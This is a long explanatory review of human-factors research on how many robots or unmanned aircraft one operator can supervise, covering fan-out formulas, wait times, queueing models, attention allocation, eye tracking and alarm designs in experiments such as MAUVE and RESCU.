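Either method can underestimate the number if there isn't enough work for more robots, a condition the researchers called task saturation. If a maze has two targets, a third robot is useless no matter how skilled the user is. Crowding has a similar effect. In early tests, all the robots started in one corner, where only a few could work at the edge of the unexplored area, and users concentrated on the robots in front. Olsen and Wood solved this by spreading the robots around the edge of the maze. They also hid the unexplored parts, because the task saturated much sooner when users could see every target from the start.

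Task saturation remains a limitation when several operators supervise robots together, according to *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo.

### The maze races

In Olsen and Wood's main experiments, people searched mazes for ten targets by dragging a goal marker for each robot. All the robots had the same controls but one of three levels of intelligence. The simple robot drove straight towards its marker until it hit an obstacle. The bouncing robot could move around obstacles but got stuck in dead ends. The planning robot could detect obstacles within a certain distance and find a path around them, so it avoided small dead ends but not large ones.

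The researchers first paid students to take part individually. Some only put in the time needed to get paid, although videotapes showed that they could easily have run more robots. The researchers then had eight people in a room race to solve the same mazes for cash prizes, and fan-out rose considerably. In the first competition, each person ran eight races with 18 robots available, making 64 runs in total. The second was the same except that the mazes had fewer obstacles.

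| Obstacle density | Robot | Mean fan-out | Mean activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Simple | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| 35% | Bouncing | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| 35% | Planning | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Simple | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Bouncing | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| 22% | Planning | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Olsen and Wood reasoned that interaction effort should depend on the interface, which was the same for all three robots. If the formula was right, smarter robots would have longer activity times and higher fan-out, but interaction effort would stay constant. Interaction effort stayed near 3, with no statistically significant differences between robots, while fan-out varied by a factor of six. The test was a competition with only eight people, so it could have missed moderate differences.

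A bigger problem with this test is that interaction effort is calculated from fan-out. Suppose a user gives 100 commands in 300 seconds, and a robot runs for 15 seconds on average after each command. The robots are active for 1,500 seconds in total, so five are active on average. Dividing 15 by 5 gives an interaction effort of 3 seconds, which is just the average time between commands (300 ÷ 100). The two are equal whatever figures are used.

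If the activity times are in seconds, people in the races gave a command about every three seconds, whichever robots they had. A designer can use this regularity to estimate how much fan-out will rise if the robots can run for longer. However, users may not have been busy for the whole three seconds. Someone who daydreamed between commands would also produce a high interaction effort, which is probably why the unmotivated students distorted the early results.

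The regularity did not hold in two later competitions. In one, the researchers cut the screen resolution from 1600 × 1200 to 800 × 600, so users had to scroll to see the whole maze. Interaction effort rose by 25% for the bouncing robots and 26% for the planning robots, as expected with a worse interface. It rose by 46% for the simple robots, although they used the same interface as the others. Their fan-out was only 1.12, so a single robot took up nearly all the user's attention. Olsen and Wood noticed that people with simple robots spent most of their time entering commands and did very little planning.

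In the other competition, Olsen and Wood varied the robots' speed. Tripling the speed of the simple robots cut fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, which means users couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time. Interaction effort rose from 3.05 to 3.67. Making the bouncing robots five times as fast cut fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62, but interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attributed the fall to less monitoring and context switching, since users had fewer robots moving at once. If they were right, an interaction time measured with two robots is too short to predict what happens with five.

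Later researchers have sometimes reduced these results to a single number. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) cites Olsen and Wood for a plateau at about eight robots, though it also reports that some tasks have no plateau. But Olsen and Wood counted active robots in the races instead of looking for a plateau, and their averages ran from 0.89 to 9.09 depending on the robot, its speed and the maze.

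### Predicting a team's performance from separate timings

Crandall and colleagues developed a way to measure neglect time and interaction time without testing every size of team. A participant guides a robot, has to leave it for a set period to do arithmetic or guide a second robot, and then returns to it. The software records how quickly the robot approaches its goal, as a share of the best possible speed. Averaging over many episodes produces one curve showing how performance declines during neglect and another showing how it recovers once the person returns. The designer chooses the lowest acceptable performance and reads both times off the curves.

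The recovery curve includes the period when the person is still working out what the robot has been doing. Performance can keep falling during that period, so the measured interaction time includes at least some of the time it takes to switch context.

In an experiment with 120 ten-minute sessions, 40 students controlled a simulated robot by steering it with a joystick, telling it what to do at the next junction, or setting a series of waypoints. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot with waypoints was still performing at about 40% of its capacity, while robots controlled in the other two ways were at or near zero.

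They repeated the comparison between junction commands and waypoints with a real robot in a condemned building, using eight people and the video game Tetris as the distraction. Waypoints still held up better under neglect, but junction commands now gave better performance while the person was attending to the robot. The real robot didn't know its own position precisely, so the waypoints people placed on the map sometimes ended up in the wrong spot. The simulation had left out this problem, which made waypoints look better than they were.

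The method also works for mixed teams. A team is feasible only if each vehicle's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. For example, an aircraft that needs attention every 50 seconds can't share an operator with one that needs 60 seconds of attention at a stretch, even if the second can then go an hour without any.

To check the predictions, Crandall and colleagues measured the curves with 13 people and then had 24 others manage teams of three simulated robots. Some robots took junction commands and others planned their own exploration. The predicted completion times were close to the real ones in simple mazes, and the method ranked the four possible teams almost correctly. Because the timings came from a separate group of people, this was a better test than the races, where the formula was partly true by arithmetic. But nobody managed more than three robots,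 so the study didn't test a predicted maximum.

As the mazes became more complex, teams made up mostly of robots with junction commands finished much faster than the method predicted. The method treated the robots as independent and predicted that a third robot would add nothing in these cases. But any robot could collect any goal, so people did better by using the robots as a team. They stationed robots in different areas, waited for goals to appear nearby, and ignored robots whose areas had none.

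### What the formulas assume

Both formulas assume that the vehicles are independent. Under Crandall and colleagues' strict definition, this means that one vehicle can't do another's job and its performance doesn't depend on the others'. The formulas also assume that the vehicles are identical, with the same neglect time and interaction time, and that the operator always notices when a vehicle needs help and turns to it as soon as the previous task is done.

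The calculation also assumes regular timing. In the example with four aircraft, A, B, C and D need attention exactly one minute apart. Neither formula includes the time an aircraft waits when two need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to estimate that one person helping ten learning robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the robots' task. It cautions that these averages don't limit how many alerts could occur at once or how long a robot could wait.

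Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, used AT ÷ IT to choose fleet sizes for a simulation in which drones inspect buildings. From trials with three pilots and the design of the mission, they estimated how often each drone would need the operator:

| Reason | How often, per drone | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Launch after charging | Once every 526 s | 5 s |
| Manual control after losing GPS | 0.4 times in 420 s | 38 s |
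| New route | 0.4 times in 420 s | 51 s |

Together, these give one interaction per drone every 263 seconds, lasting 24.8 seconds on average. Dividing 263 by 24.8 gives a fan-out of 10.6. Six experienced pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each. The simulation paused three times per session while the pilots answered questions about the state of the drones. Their average score was 0.86 out of 1 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen.

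The plateau method would put the limit above 10.6 drones, because the pilots were still inspecting more points in total with 15 drones than with 10. The average number of inspection points per drone was 39.6 with 5 drones, 38.2 with 10 and 32.1 with 15, or about 198, 382 and 482 points in total. There were only 532 points, however, so task saturation may explain part of the drop in points per drone. The scores on the drones' state suggest a limit between 5 and 10.

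Xu and colleagues described a fan-out of 10.6 as an upper bound for reliable drones and five to ten as the practical range. They noted that a real mission would probably have longer interactions and shorter activity times than the simulation, which would lower the fan-out. Because the study had only six pilots, even the practical range is a rough guide.

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) revise the formula to address the problem that Olsen and Wood had with neglect time. They argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can run alone with how long the user thinks it can, so they measure the two separately. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the further the user's estimate is from that ability, the further actual fan-out falls below the limit. In their study, the two most common formulas overestimated fan-out, and the new one was more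 accurate.

Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found the same advantage across three experiments and pointed out that the older formulas also assume the operator deals with vehicles one at a time. They therefore can't predict fan-out when one command goes to a whole group. Perkins extended the new model to cover group commands, which allowed larger teams but made it harder for the operator to observe and direct individual robots.

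## Why do operators handle fewer vehicles than the basic formula predicts?

The basic formula for fan-out, NT ÷ IT + 1, works for an operator who attends to each aircraft as soon as it needs help, but real operators often leave aircraft waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured this waiting in a simulator and added it to the formula, which lowered the predicted number of aircraft by 36% to 67%.

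### Three kinds of waiting

Suppose a closed patch of airspace blocks the routes of aircraft B and C at 10:12. The operator starts with B and takes 80 seconds to find a way around, while B circles in an interaction wait. C also circles, in a queue wait, because the operator can solve only one difficult problem at a time. Aircraft A finished its last job at 10:11, but the operator doesn't realize until 10:17 that it has nothing to do. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this third kind of wait, called an "unnoticed wait" here, to a loss of situation awareness.

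Interaction waits are short when a pilot steers by hand, because each correction takes only a moment. They can be long when the operator has to plan a whole new mission. Cummings and Mitchell treated them as part of interaction time (IT) and added the other two as wait time (WT):

WT = queue waits + unnoticed waits

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

Suppose each aircraft can fly alone for 600 seconds and then needs 80 seconds of attention. Without waits, the operator can handle 8.5 aircraft:

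FO = 600 ÷ 80 + 1 = 8.5

If each aircraft also spends 35 seconds in the queue and 85 seconds unnoticed, the number drops to four:

FO = 600 ÷ (80 + 35 + 85) + 1 = 4

The new formula treats waiting as if it used up the operator's time. This makes sense for unnoticed waits, because Cummings and Mitchell counted only periods when the operator was doing nothing else. It makes less sense for queue waits, because while C is in the queue, the operator is working on B, and B's interaction time already includes those seconds. Counting them again makes the result too low, though only slightly in this example, where the formula gives 4.6 without the queue wait.

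The result is also too high because queues get longer as the fleet grows, so waits measured with four aircraft underestimate the waits with eight. Cummings and Mitchell offered the formula as a more cautious upper limit, not as a prediction of the exact number of aircraft a person could control.

### The MAUVE experiment

The waits were measured in MAUVE (Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment), a testbed in which one person supervises four identical aircraft attacking enemy air defences. Each aircraft takes off with a planned route and a list of targets, and has to hit each one within a set period. One screen shows a map, and the other shows the schedule, the state of each aircraft, and a chat window in which commanders send orders and ask questions.

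The operator has to change the plan when a new threat or target appears, when commanders change their orders, or when a fault forces an aircraft to return to base. The operator can also ask for a later deadline. The simulated commanders nearly always agree if the request comes 15 minutes ahead, and never agree at the last moment.

The experiment compared four kinds of help with the schedule:

| Version | What the operator sees | Who arms and fires the weapons |
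|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of deadlines, arrival times and the next expected action | The operator |
| Passive | The same information as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and schedule changes recommended | The operator |
| Super-active | The timeline, with 30 seconds to veto each arming or firing | The computer, unless the operator objects |

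The super-active version is an example of management by exception.

Twelve people took part, three with each version. None had operated real drones, but nine had flown aircraft. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and had to complete a practice session with no more than two mistakes. Each then did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time.

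The software recorded an interaction wait from the moment the operator selected an aircraft with a problem until the operator sent a solution. It recorded a queue wait when several aircraft needed help and the operator went straight from one to the next. It recorded an unnoticed wait when an aircraft needed help and the operator was inactive. Typically, the operator had forgotten to fire and left an aircraft circling, or had let one fly into a threat area.

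An operator who had not yet clicked may already have been thinking about the problem, so the figures for unnoticed waiting are probably somewhat too high.

### Most of the waiting was unnoticed

Unnoticed waits were the longest on average, at 263.7 seconds, compared with 81.5 seconds for interaction waits and 35.0 seconds for queue waits. They varied widely, with a standard deviation of 239.7 seconds, and made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

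Cummings and Mitchell then put the wait times from the busier session into their new formula. For the super-active version, it predicted 36% fewer aircraft than the basic formula did, even though the computer did the arming and firing. The largest drop among the four versions was 67%. For the active version, the limit from the new formula was below the four aircraft that operators were supervising.

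Adding any waiting time to the formula lowers the predicted number of aircraft, so the experiment could show only how large the drop was. It didn't test the predictions, because every participant supervised four aircraft rather than the six or eight that a formula might allow.

A speeded-up clock lowers fan-out, but it has less effect on the percentage drop from the basic formula to the new one. In the invented example, normal speed would raise the neglect time to 2,400 seconds. If the other times stayed the same, the basic formula would give 31 aircraft and the new formula 13, so waiting would still cut the total by more than half. But at normal speed, operators would have longer quiet periods when their attention could drift.

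In the original report on the experiment, Mitchell and colleagues concluded that there must be a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise, because unnoticed waiting is hard to eliminate. Such waiting was common with these four displays, but the experiment didn't show how much a better display or alarm could reduce it.

### Why the recommendations backfired

The active version was supposed to help operators avoid overload by spreading out their work. In the busier session, its users scored significantly lower than the other three groups and had as much queueing as people using the manual table.

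*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a companion paper by Cummings and Mitchell, explains what went wrong. The computer searched the next 15 minutes for periods when several aircraft would have to arm, fire or check damage at once. It highlighted them by muting the colours of the rest of the timeline, and recommended a change, such as moving a deadline.

The computer considered only one conflict at a time, so resolving one could create another. Suppose aircraft A and D are both due to fire at 10:40. The operator gets D's deadline moved to 10:44, but now D conflicts with B. The operator starts working on the new conflict and doesn't notice that C has been circling since 10:29.

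The computer's predictions for the next five minutes were fairly reliable, but those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less reliable. The display highlighted them all the same way, and operators under pressure treated them as equally likely and spent time preventing conflicts that might never happen.

The remedy also added work, because the operator had to request each delay and moving one target usually changed the arrival times at all the later ones. In the busier session, people with the active version made 27 requests on average, while no other group averaged more than 16. Most of their queue waits built up late in the session, when they faced several difficult changes of plan at once.

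These problems came from the particular display and don't show that recommendations are harmful in general. A designer could highlight only the next five minutes, or make distant conflicts fainter.

### How operators coped when overloaded

In the busier session, some operators became overwhelmed, and the companion paper compares two of them. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time, missed three targets and let one aircraft briefly enter a hazardous area. The other tried to manage all four at once, left one circling for nearly five minutes, missed six targets, sent an aircraft through a threat area and eventually sent two home. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that concentrating on fewer aircraft for short periods works better, but a difference in skill could also explain the results.

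People using the super-active version did best on questions about what was happening, probably because they had more time to look at the screens. They did no better at predicting what would happen next.

Commanders sometimes cancelled a target through the chat window, but operators across all the groups still destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busier session and one in the quieter session. People with the super-active and manual versions made more of these mistakes than those with the passive or active versions, though the differences were not statistically significant. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that the super-active group had become complacent and let the computer fire without checking its orders. Complacency about automatic firing can't be the whole explanation, because people with the manual version fired every weapon themselves.

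### How much three people per group can show

With three people in each group, one unusually forgetful operator can change the result for a version of the display. Cummings and Mitchell warned that the small number of participants limits how widely the results apply.

The comparison between the quieter and busier sessions is stronger, because all 12 people did both. Queue waits and unnoticed waits both rose significantly in the busier session (p = 0.001 for each). But that session also grouped events so that two or three came within a minute. Grouping alone would lengthen queues, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of having more events.

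The finding that most waiting was unnoticed also draws on all 12 people, and the margin was large.

The comparisons between versions are much weaker. Interaction waits differed significantly (p = 0.003) and were shorter with the active and super-active versions. But the overall differences in queue waits (p = 0.063), unnoticed waits (p = 0.144) and scores (p = 0.076) were not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The poor result for the active version is plausible because the delay requests help explain it, but it comes from only three people. Each figure for the drop in capacity also comes from three people, so 36% and 67% only roughly illustrate how much waiting can reduce capacity.

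### Why operators struggle before they are fully busy

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies to support the 70% ceiling on utilization. In one, by Cummings and Guerlain, people redirected 8, 12 or 16 in-flight missiles to urgent targets while doing side tasks.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, helps explain why trouble starts well before 100%. A standard textbook model describes one mechanic looking after several machines that break down at random. The same model can describe an operator with N aircraft. Suppose neglect time and interaction time still average 600 and 80 seconds, but both vary randomly, with many short times and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). Suppose also that the operator notices every problem immediately. Let r = IT ÷ NT. The probability that no aircraft needs help is:

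P₀ = 1 ÷ [1 + N × r + N × (N − 1) × r² + … + N! × rᴺ]

The operator is busy the rest of the time:

utilization = 1 − P₀

On average, each aircraft goes through a cycle of flying alone, waiting and getting help. During one cycle, the operator helps N aircraft, which takes N × IT seconds of work. The length of the cycle is therefore N × IT ÷ utilization. Subtracting the time spent flying alone and getting help leaves the queue wait:

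average queue wait = N × IT ÷ utilization − NT − IT

| Aircraft | Utilization | Average queue wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45% | 35 s |
| 6 | 64% | 72 s |
| 8 | 79% | 128 s |
| 10 | 90% | 208 s |

Doubling the fleet from four to eight vehicles makes the average wait almost four times as long. Waits keep growing past the 70% threshold, but performance doesn't suddenly collapse there, so the threshold is better understood as a rule of thumb.

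The basic formula predicts that 8.5 of these aircraft would keep the operator busy all the time. In the queueing model, even ten leave the operator some idle time, because an aircraft that is already waiting doesn't create new work.

### Simulating an operator whose attention varies

Operators may also take longer to notice problems when they are very busy. Nehme built this delay into the computer model of an operator supervising the vehicles in RESCHU. The simulated operator handles one job at a time.

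Nehme added a delay that depends on the operator's utilization. The delay is shortest at moderate utilization and longer when the operator has too little or too much to do. If a vehicle takes 107 seconds to reach its next site and the operator needs another 20 seconds to notice its arrival, the request joins the simulated queue after 127 seconds.

To check the curve, Nehme used the experiment with 74 people and measured how long they took to react when a threat area moved onto a vehicle's path. In both mixed teams, people reacted more slowly when they were busy 80–90% of the time than when they were busy 40–60% of the time. In the team with two types of vehicle, people also reacted more slowly at 30–40% than at 40–70%, but in the team with three types, they reacted faster at 30–40% than at 60–70%. The data therefore support the idea that very busy people react late, but not that people with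 little to do also react late.

An operator who reacts slowly may still have been aware of the threat, especially as participants competing for the prize had a reason to ignore some threats. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, call these delays "attention inefficiencies", a broader term that fits the measurement better. They found that the simulation reproduced the data and predicted results for other teams more accurately when it included the link between utilization and delay. Their experiment also had 74 participants and was apparently the same one, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation.

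### How well the simulations matched real operators

Nehme first gave the simulation the timings of each of the three vehicle teams and ran it 5,000 times. The simulated scores, search waits and utilization were all within the 95% confidence intervals of the real averages. This was a fairly easy test, because the timings came from the same sessions the simulation was meant to reproduce.

In a harder test, Nehme used data from the team with two types of vehicle to predict the results for the other two teams. The predictions for five identical aircraft were again within the confidence intervals. For the team with three types, the simulation overestimated the score and underestimated utilization. Its operators took 27.6 seconds per search instead of 24.4, perhaps because they felt less rushed, and they prioritized their tasks differently. The prediction for search waits was accurate only because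 these two errors cancelled out.

Operators change how they work when the fleet changes, so a model that keeps their habits fixed can give wrong predictions. Nehme's simulation also gave every simulated operator the same strategy, and its results varied less between sessions than those of real operators.

The older experiment with ground robots provided a test with different fleet sizes. People supervised two, four, six or eight robots, with or without software that helped them make decisions. These are the cases in which the simulated averages fell outside the 95% confidence intervals:

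| Condition | Score | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| With decision support | None | 2 robots |
| Without decision support | 2 and 8 robots | 2 and 4 robots |

The simulation predicted more accurately when software made more of the decisions, probably because software is more predictable than people. When Nehme removed the attention delay, the simulation tended to overestimate both scores and utilization for four, six and eight robots. It was most accurate with a curve that had no delay between 30% and 70% utilization. But Nehme chose the size of the delay to minimize errors on these same data, so some improvement was inevitable.

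Nehme also added identical vehicles to the RESCHU simulation until the operator was busy almost all the time, which took about nine. The basic formula gives 5.7 for the identical aircraft in RESCHU. With nine vehicles, many would be waiting, so the higher figure doesn't mean that a person could supervise that many well.

*Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles* extends the method to teams of three operators, each controlling several vehicles. The experiment varied how the team divided its work and how often outside events occurred. The simulation matched the observed results within 95% confidence intervals in all four conditions, but according to the paper, more data is needed to show whether it can predict new results.

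### Warning operators before they miss something

These formulas and simulations mostly describe averages over a session, so they can't be used to warn an operator that a particular aircraft is about to fly into danger. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) presents a model that predicts such failures as they develop. It combines the time the operator has left to act with eye-tracking data on where the operator is looking. If an aircraft will reach a hazardous area in 20 seconds and the operator hasn't looked at the aircraft for a minute, the risk is high.

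The model also worked on variations of the original task. Breslow and colleagues then used it to alert operators when it predicted that they would fail to protect an aircraft. The alerts halved the rate of damage to the aircraft compared with no alerts.

That comparison doesn't show how much the eye tracking helped. A simple alarm for every aircraft near a hazard might have worked as well, or it might have gone off so often that operators ignored it. Either way, the result makes Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion about a clear upper limit less certain, because a well-timed warning can prevent at least some of the problems that operators miss.

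## How do operators divide their attention among vehicles?

An operator with four aircraft can usually work on only one at a time, so every minute or so they have to decide which to work on next. Suppose the operator spends 80 seconds improving aircraft A's route while aircraft C circles, waiting for new instructions. The delay to C far outweighs the small improvement to A's route, but the operator's utilization (the share of time they are busy) is the same as if they had helped C.

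Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, proposed measuring this choice separately. They sorted the measures of a team into three classes:

| Class | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction efficiency | What a vehicle gains from the operator's attention | Interaction time, performance during the interaction |
| Neglect efficiency | How a vehicle performs while the operator is busy elsewhere | Neglect time, performance during neglect |
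| Attention allocation efficiency | How well the operator divides time among the vehicles | Time taken to choose a vehicle, unnoticed waits, share of choices that were the best available |

They included performance as well as times because a short interaction isn't always a good one. A vehicle's average performance over one cycle is:

average performance = (IT × performance while attended + NT × performance while neglected) ÷ (IT + NT)

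Suppose a careful operator spends 60 seconds planning a route, during which the aircraft performs at 50% of its best. The aircraft then flies alone for 180 seconds at 90%, so its average is 80%. A hasty operator plans in 30 seconds, but the worse route limits the aircraft to 60% afterwards, and the average drops to 59%. The basic fan-out formula nevertheless gives seven aircraft for the hasty operator and only four for the careful one.

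### The RESCU experiment

Crandall and Cummings tested the scheme in RESCU (Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles), a different testbed from the similarly named RESCHU. The ground-robot data that Nehme used to check the computer model of the operator apparently came from RESCU.

The operator sends simulated robots into an unknown maze to collect objects. When a robot reaches an object, the operator has to find a given city on a map of the United States, which stands in for identifying a target in a camera image. The robot then carries the object to an exit. After eight minutes, the maze blows up and destroys any robots still inside. The score is the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost. A warning appears beside a robot's button when the robot has reached its goal, found an object or needs to leave.

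Twelve people, ten of them students, each did six sessions. They worked with two, four, six and eight robots in varying order, then repeated their first two team sizes. With two robots, they averaged just under eight of the 22 objects. The average rose by about three objects as teams grew to six robots, then levelled off. Larger teams also fetched objects from deeper in the maze, so the count understates the extra work they did. But people lost significantly more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The best results came with four to six robots.

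The timings come from Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, a companion paper on the same experiment. The last two columns apply the fan-out formulas to them:

| Robots | Interaction time | Neglect time | Wait time | Basic formula | Formula with waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 s | 22.3 s | 8.7 s | 2.2 | 1.8 |
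| 4 | 16.9 s | 36.6 s | 26.9 s | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.8 s | 44.7 s | 45.0 s | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 s | 52.2 s | 67.6 s | 4.3 | 1.6 |

Neglect time more than doubled when people supervised eight robots instead of two, although the robots' abilities stayed the same. People with two robots had time to spare and kept rerouting them before they arrived. With eight, they intervened less and sent the robots to more distant goals. A designer who timed people with two robots would therefore conclude that one person could supervise only about two.

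The formula with waits gives nearly the same estimate whichever team's timings are used, but at fewer than two robots per operator, the estimate is far too low. People did best with four to six. A likely reason is that the formula counts queue waits twice, which matters more when robots spend longer in the queue. With eight robots, a full cycle of interaction, neglect and waiting lasted about 136 seconds, and the eight interactions took up 126 of them. The operator was busy 93% of the time, so most robots were waiting while the operator worked on another.

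Interaction time did not increase with team size, although checking the fleet and switching between vehicles were expected to take longer with more vehicles. Operators took about 1.7 seconds to choose the next robot whatever the team size, but their choices got worse in larger teams. Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to estimate which robot the operator should have helped at each moment, and operators picked that robot less often as teams grew.

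### Predicting one team size from another

Crandall and Cummings also built a simulation from data recorded with a single team size. It modeled how robots behaved with and without an operator's attention, how long operators took to choose a robot, and which one they chose. They ran it 10,000 times for each prediction.

The simulation reproduced the general trend in objects collected and robots lost, though it was slightly pessimistic. Its predictions got worse as the team size differed more from the one used to collect the data, and they were worst when the data came from teams of only two robots. People with two robots give them more attention than they need, and the simulation applied that behavior to teams of eight. To predict how people will manage eight vehicles, a designer would do better to test them with six than with two.

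### How people choose the next vehicle

Participants in the RESCU studies received no instructions about which robot to help first. Crandall and Cummings (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, report that participants made up their own priorities during practice, often describing them aloud, and that these priorities varied from person to person.

Operators can attend to vehicles in a simple fixed order or by urgency. Suppose aircraft A needs 60 seconds of attention with no deadline, while aircraft B needs 30 seconds and will enter closed airspace in 40. An operator who starts with A reaches B 20 seconds too late, but one who goes by urgency starts with B and can help both. A fixed order, however, gives every aircraft a regular check, including one with a slow fuel leak that hasn't set off any warning.

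Operators can also attend to whichever vehicle is most noticeable, which works only if the display makes important problems stand out. They can stay too long on one vehicle or kind of problem, as some participants in the MAUVE experiment did with their schedules.

Operators sometimes do better by leaving a vehicle unused. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) looked at how 16 people in RESCU spent each minute. With eight robots, the average operator sent more than six into the maze in the first minute, although people generally scored higher with six robots than with eight. Only three of the 16 left some robots unused. Many also sent in too many robots in the sixth and seventh minutes, then spent the last minute pulling them out with nothing collected, often too late. Poor decisions about how many robots to use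 therefore caused part of the drop in performance with eight.

### Predicting neglect from eye movements

Mouse clicks show which vehicle the operator is working on, but not which others they have checked. In *Single operator, multiple robots*, Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton (2010) used eye movements to model an operator's situation awareness. Their model focuses on perception, the first step in situation awareness, because an operator is unlikely to react to a change in a vehicle they haven't looked at.

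The time since an operator last looked at an aircraft isn't enough to predict trouble, because the operator can safely ignore some aircraft for much longer than others. Breslow, McCurry, Trafton and colleagues therefore based the model behind their overload alerts on a version of fan-out that changes from moment to moment.

Devlin, Brown and colleagues tracked the eyes of 60 naval flight students supervising simulated aircraft while the workload changed at a slow, medium or fast pace. They found that measures of how the students scanned the screen could predict how their performance would change.

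### Returning to a vehicle after a break

People in RESCU took 1.7 seconds to choose a robot, but this was only part of the time they spent switching. They also needed time to catch up with the robot's situation, which is included in the recorded interaction time and not reported separately.

Interruptions make the problem worse because several vehicles can change while the operator is away. During a two-minute phone call, vehicle A may finish its job, B may get a new route and C may lose its radio link. The operator then has to find out what has changed before choosing the next vehicle. St. John and Smallman write in *Getting Back Up to Speed* that people are notoriously bad at noticing such changes.

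Designers can help by showing the operator what happened. Scott, Mercier and colleagues designed two displays that replay events for someone returning to a group of simulated aircraft, after earlier recovery aids had limited success. A drawback of replays is that the aircraft keep flying while the operator watches. A list of changes would be quicker to read, but the operator would have to work out how the changes fit together.

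*Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*, from the University of Waterloo, reports a later experiment by Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings in which an aid helped people recover from interruptions faster and more accurately. The experiment simulated a mission commander overseeing a team of operators, so the result may not fully apply to one person giving orders to each aircraft.

### Alerts

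In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) tested whether an alert helps people notice a stopped robot while they are busy with another task. Sixteen people solved arithmetic problems while guiding a simulated robot through a maze, either by steering it directly or by setting waypoints for it to follow. The robot sometimes got stuck.

Without an alert, people using waypoints were significantly slower to notice and deal with a stopped robot. The robot needed less attention, so they had become absorbed in the arithmetic. A beep and a flashing icon removed the difference. This suggests that alerts matter more as vehicles get better at working alone.

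In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested alerts with larger teams of robots in two experiments from 2011 and 2012. Operators used robots with cameras to search a simulated office building for victims. The robots followed planned paths, but when one broke down, the operator had to steer it by hand to its next waypoint.

In the earlier experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions. One session had no alarms, one had a panel showing every robot in trouble, and one showed a single alarm at a time, oldest first. All the breakdowns were equally hard to fix, so the order of repairs should have made no difference. If people could be directed to a particular robot without extra mental effort, both kinds of alarm should have worked equally well.

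Over a session, the delays before people selected a broken robot totaled 933 seconds with the full panel, 1,120 with one alarm at a time and 1,210 without alarms. Only the difference between the full panel and no alarms was clearly significant. People with the full panel were also quicker to select a robot when a victim came into its camera view, but they found no more victims and searched no more of the building than people without alarms.

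The full panel may also have slowed people down when marking victims. After selecting a robot with a victim in view, they took 17.6 seconds to mark the victim on the map, compared with 14.9 seconds without alarms. People who have to keep checking every robot may have a better idea of where each one is. The result is somewhat uncertain because the paper's summary table gives the opposite order from the reported times.

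### Putting requests in order

If robots report their own problems, the repairs form a queue, and software can choose the order in which the operator does them. Suppose three repairs of 80, 20 and 10 seconds are waiting. In that order, the robots wait 0, 80 and 100 seconds, an average of 60. If the operator starts with the shortest repair, they wait 0, 10 and 30 seconds, an average of about 13, and the operator's total work is the same.

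Doing the shortest job first minimizes the average wait when all the jobs are already in the queue and equally important. But it can be a bad rule for aircraft. If the 80-second job is a new route for an aircraft about to enter closed airspace, leaving it until last could be disastrous. In a busy session, new short jobs can also keep pushing a long one back.

Lewis and colleagues tested this rule with another 30 people, each supervising eight robots. Some robots got stuck, some obeyed commands two or three seconds late, and some had a frozen camera picture or stopped updating their position on the map. Ten people in a pretest had shown how long each kind of repair took. Operators saw every alarm, only the alarm with the shortest repair time, or only the oldest alarm.

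| Average per session | All alarms | Shortest repair first | Oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns repaired | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Total time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 389 s | 478 s | 583 s |
| False or duplicate marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Victims on camera but never marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |

People who saw every alarm repaired significantly more robots and marked victims faster than those who saw the oldest alarm first. People given the shortest-first rule repaired nearly as many robots as those who chose freely. In theory, they should have repaired more, unless the people choosing freely were already following that rule.

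The bottom row seems to favour the ordered queues. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people who didn't have to choose a robot had more attention left for victims, but the difference may also come from how many victims appeared on camera. The three groups of sessions did not differ significantly in the number of victims found. If one group found about as many victims as another but missed four more, then more victims must have appeared on its cameras, perhaps because more of its robots were working.

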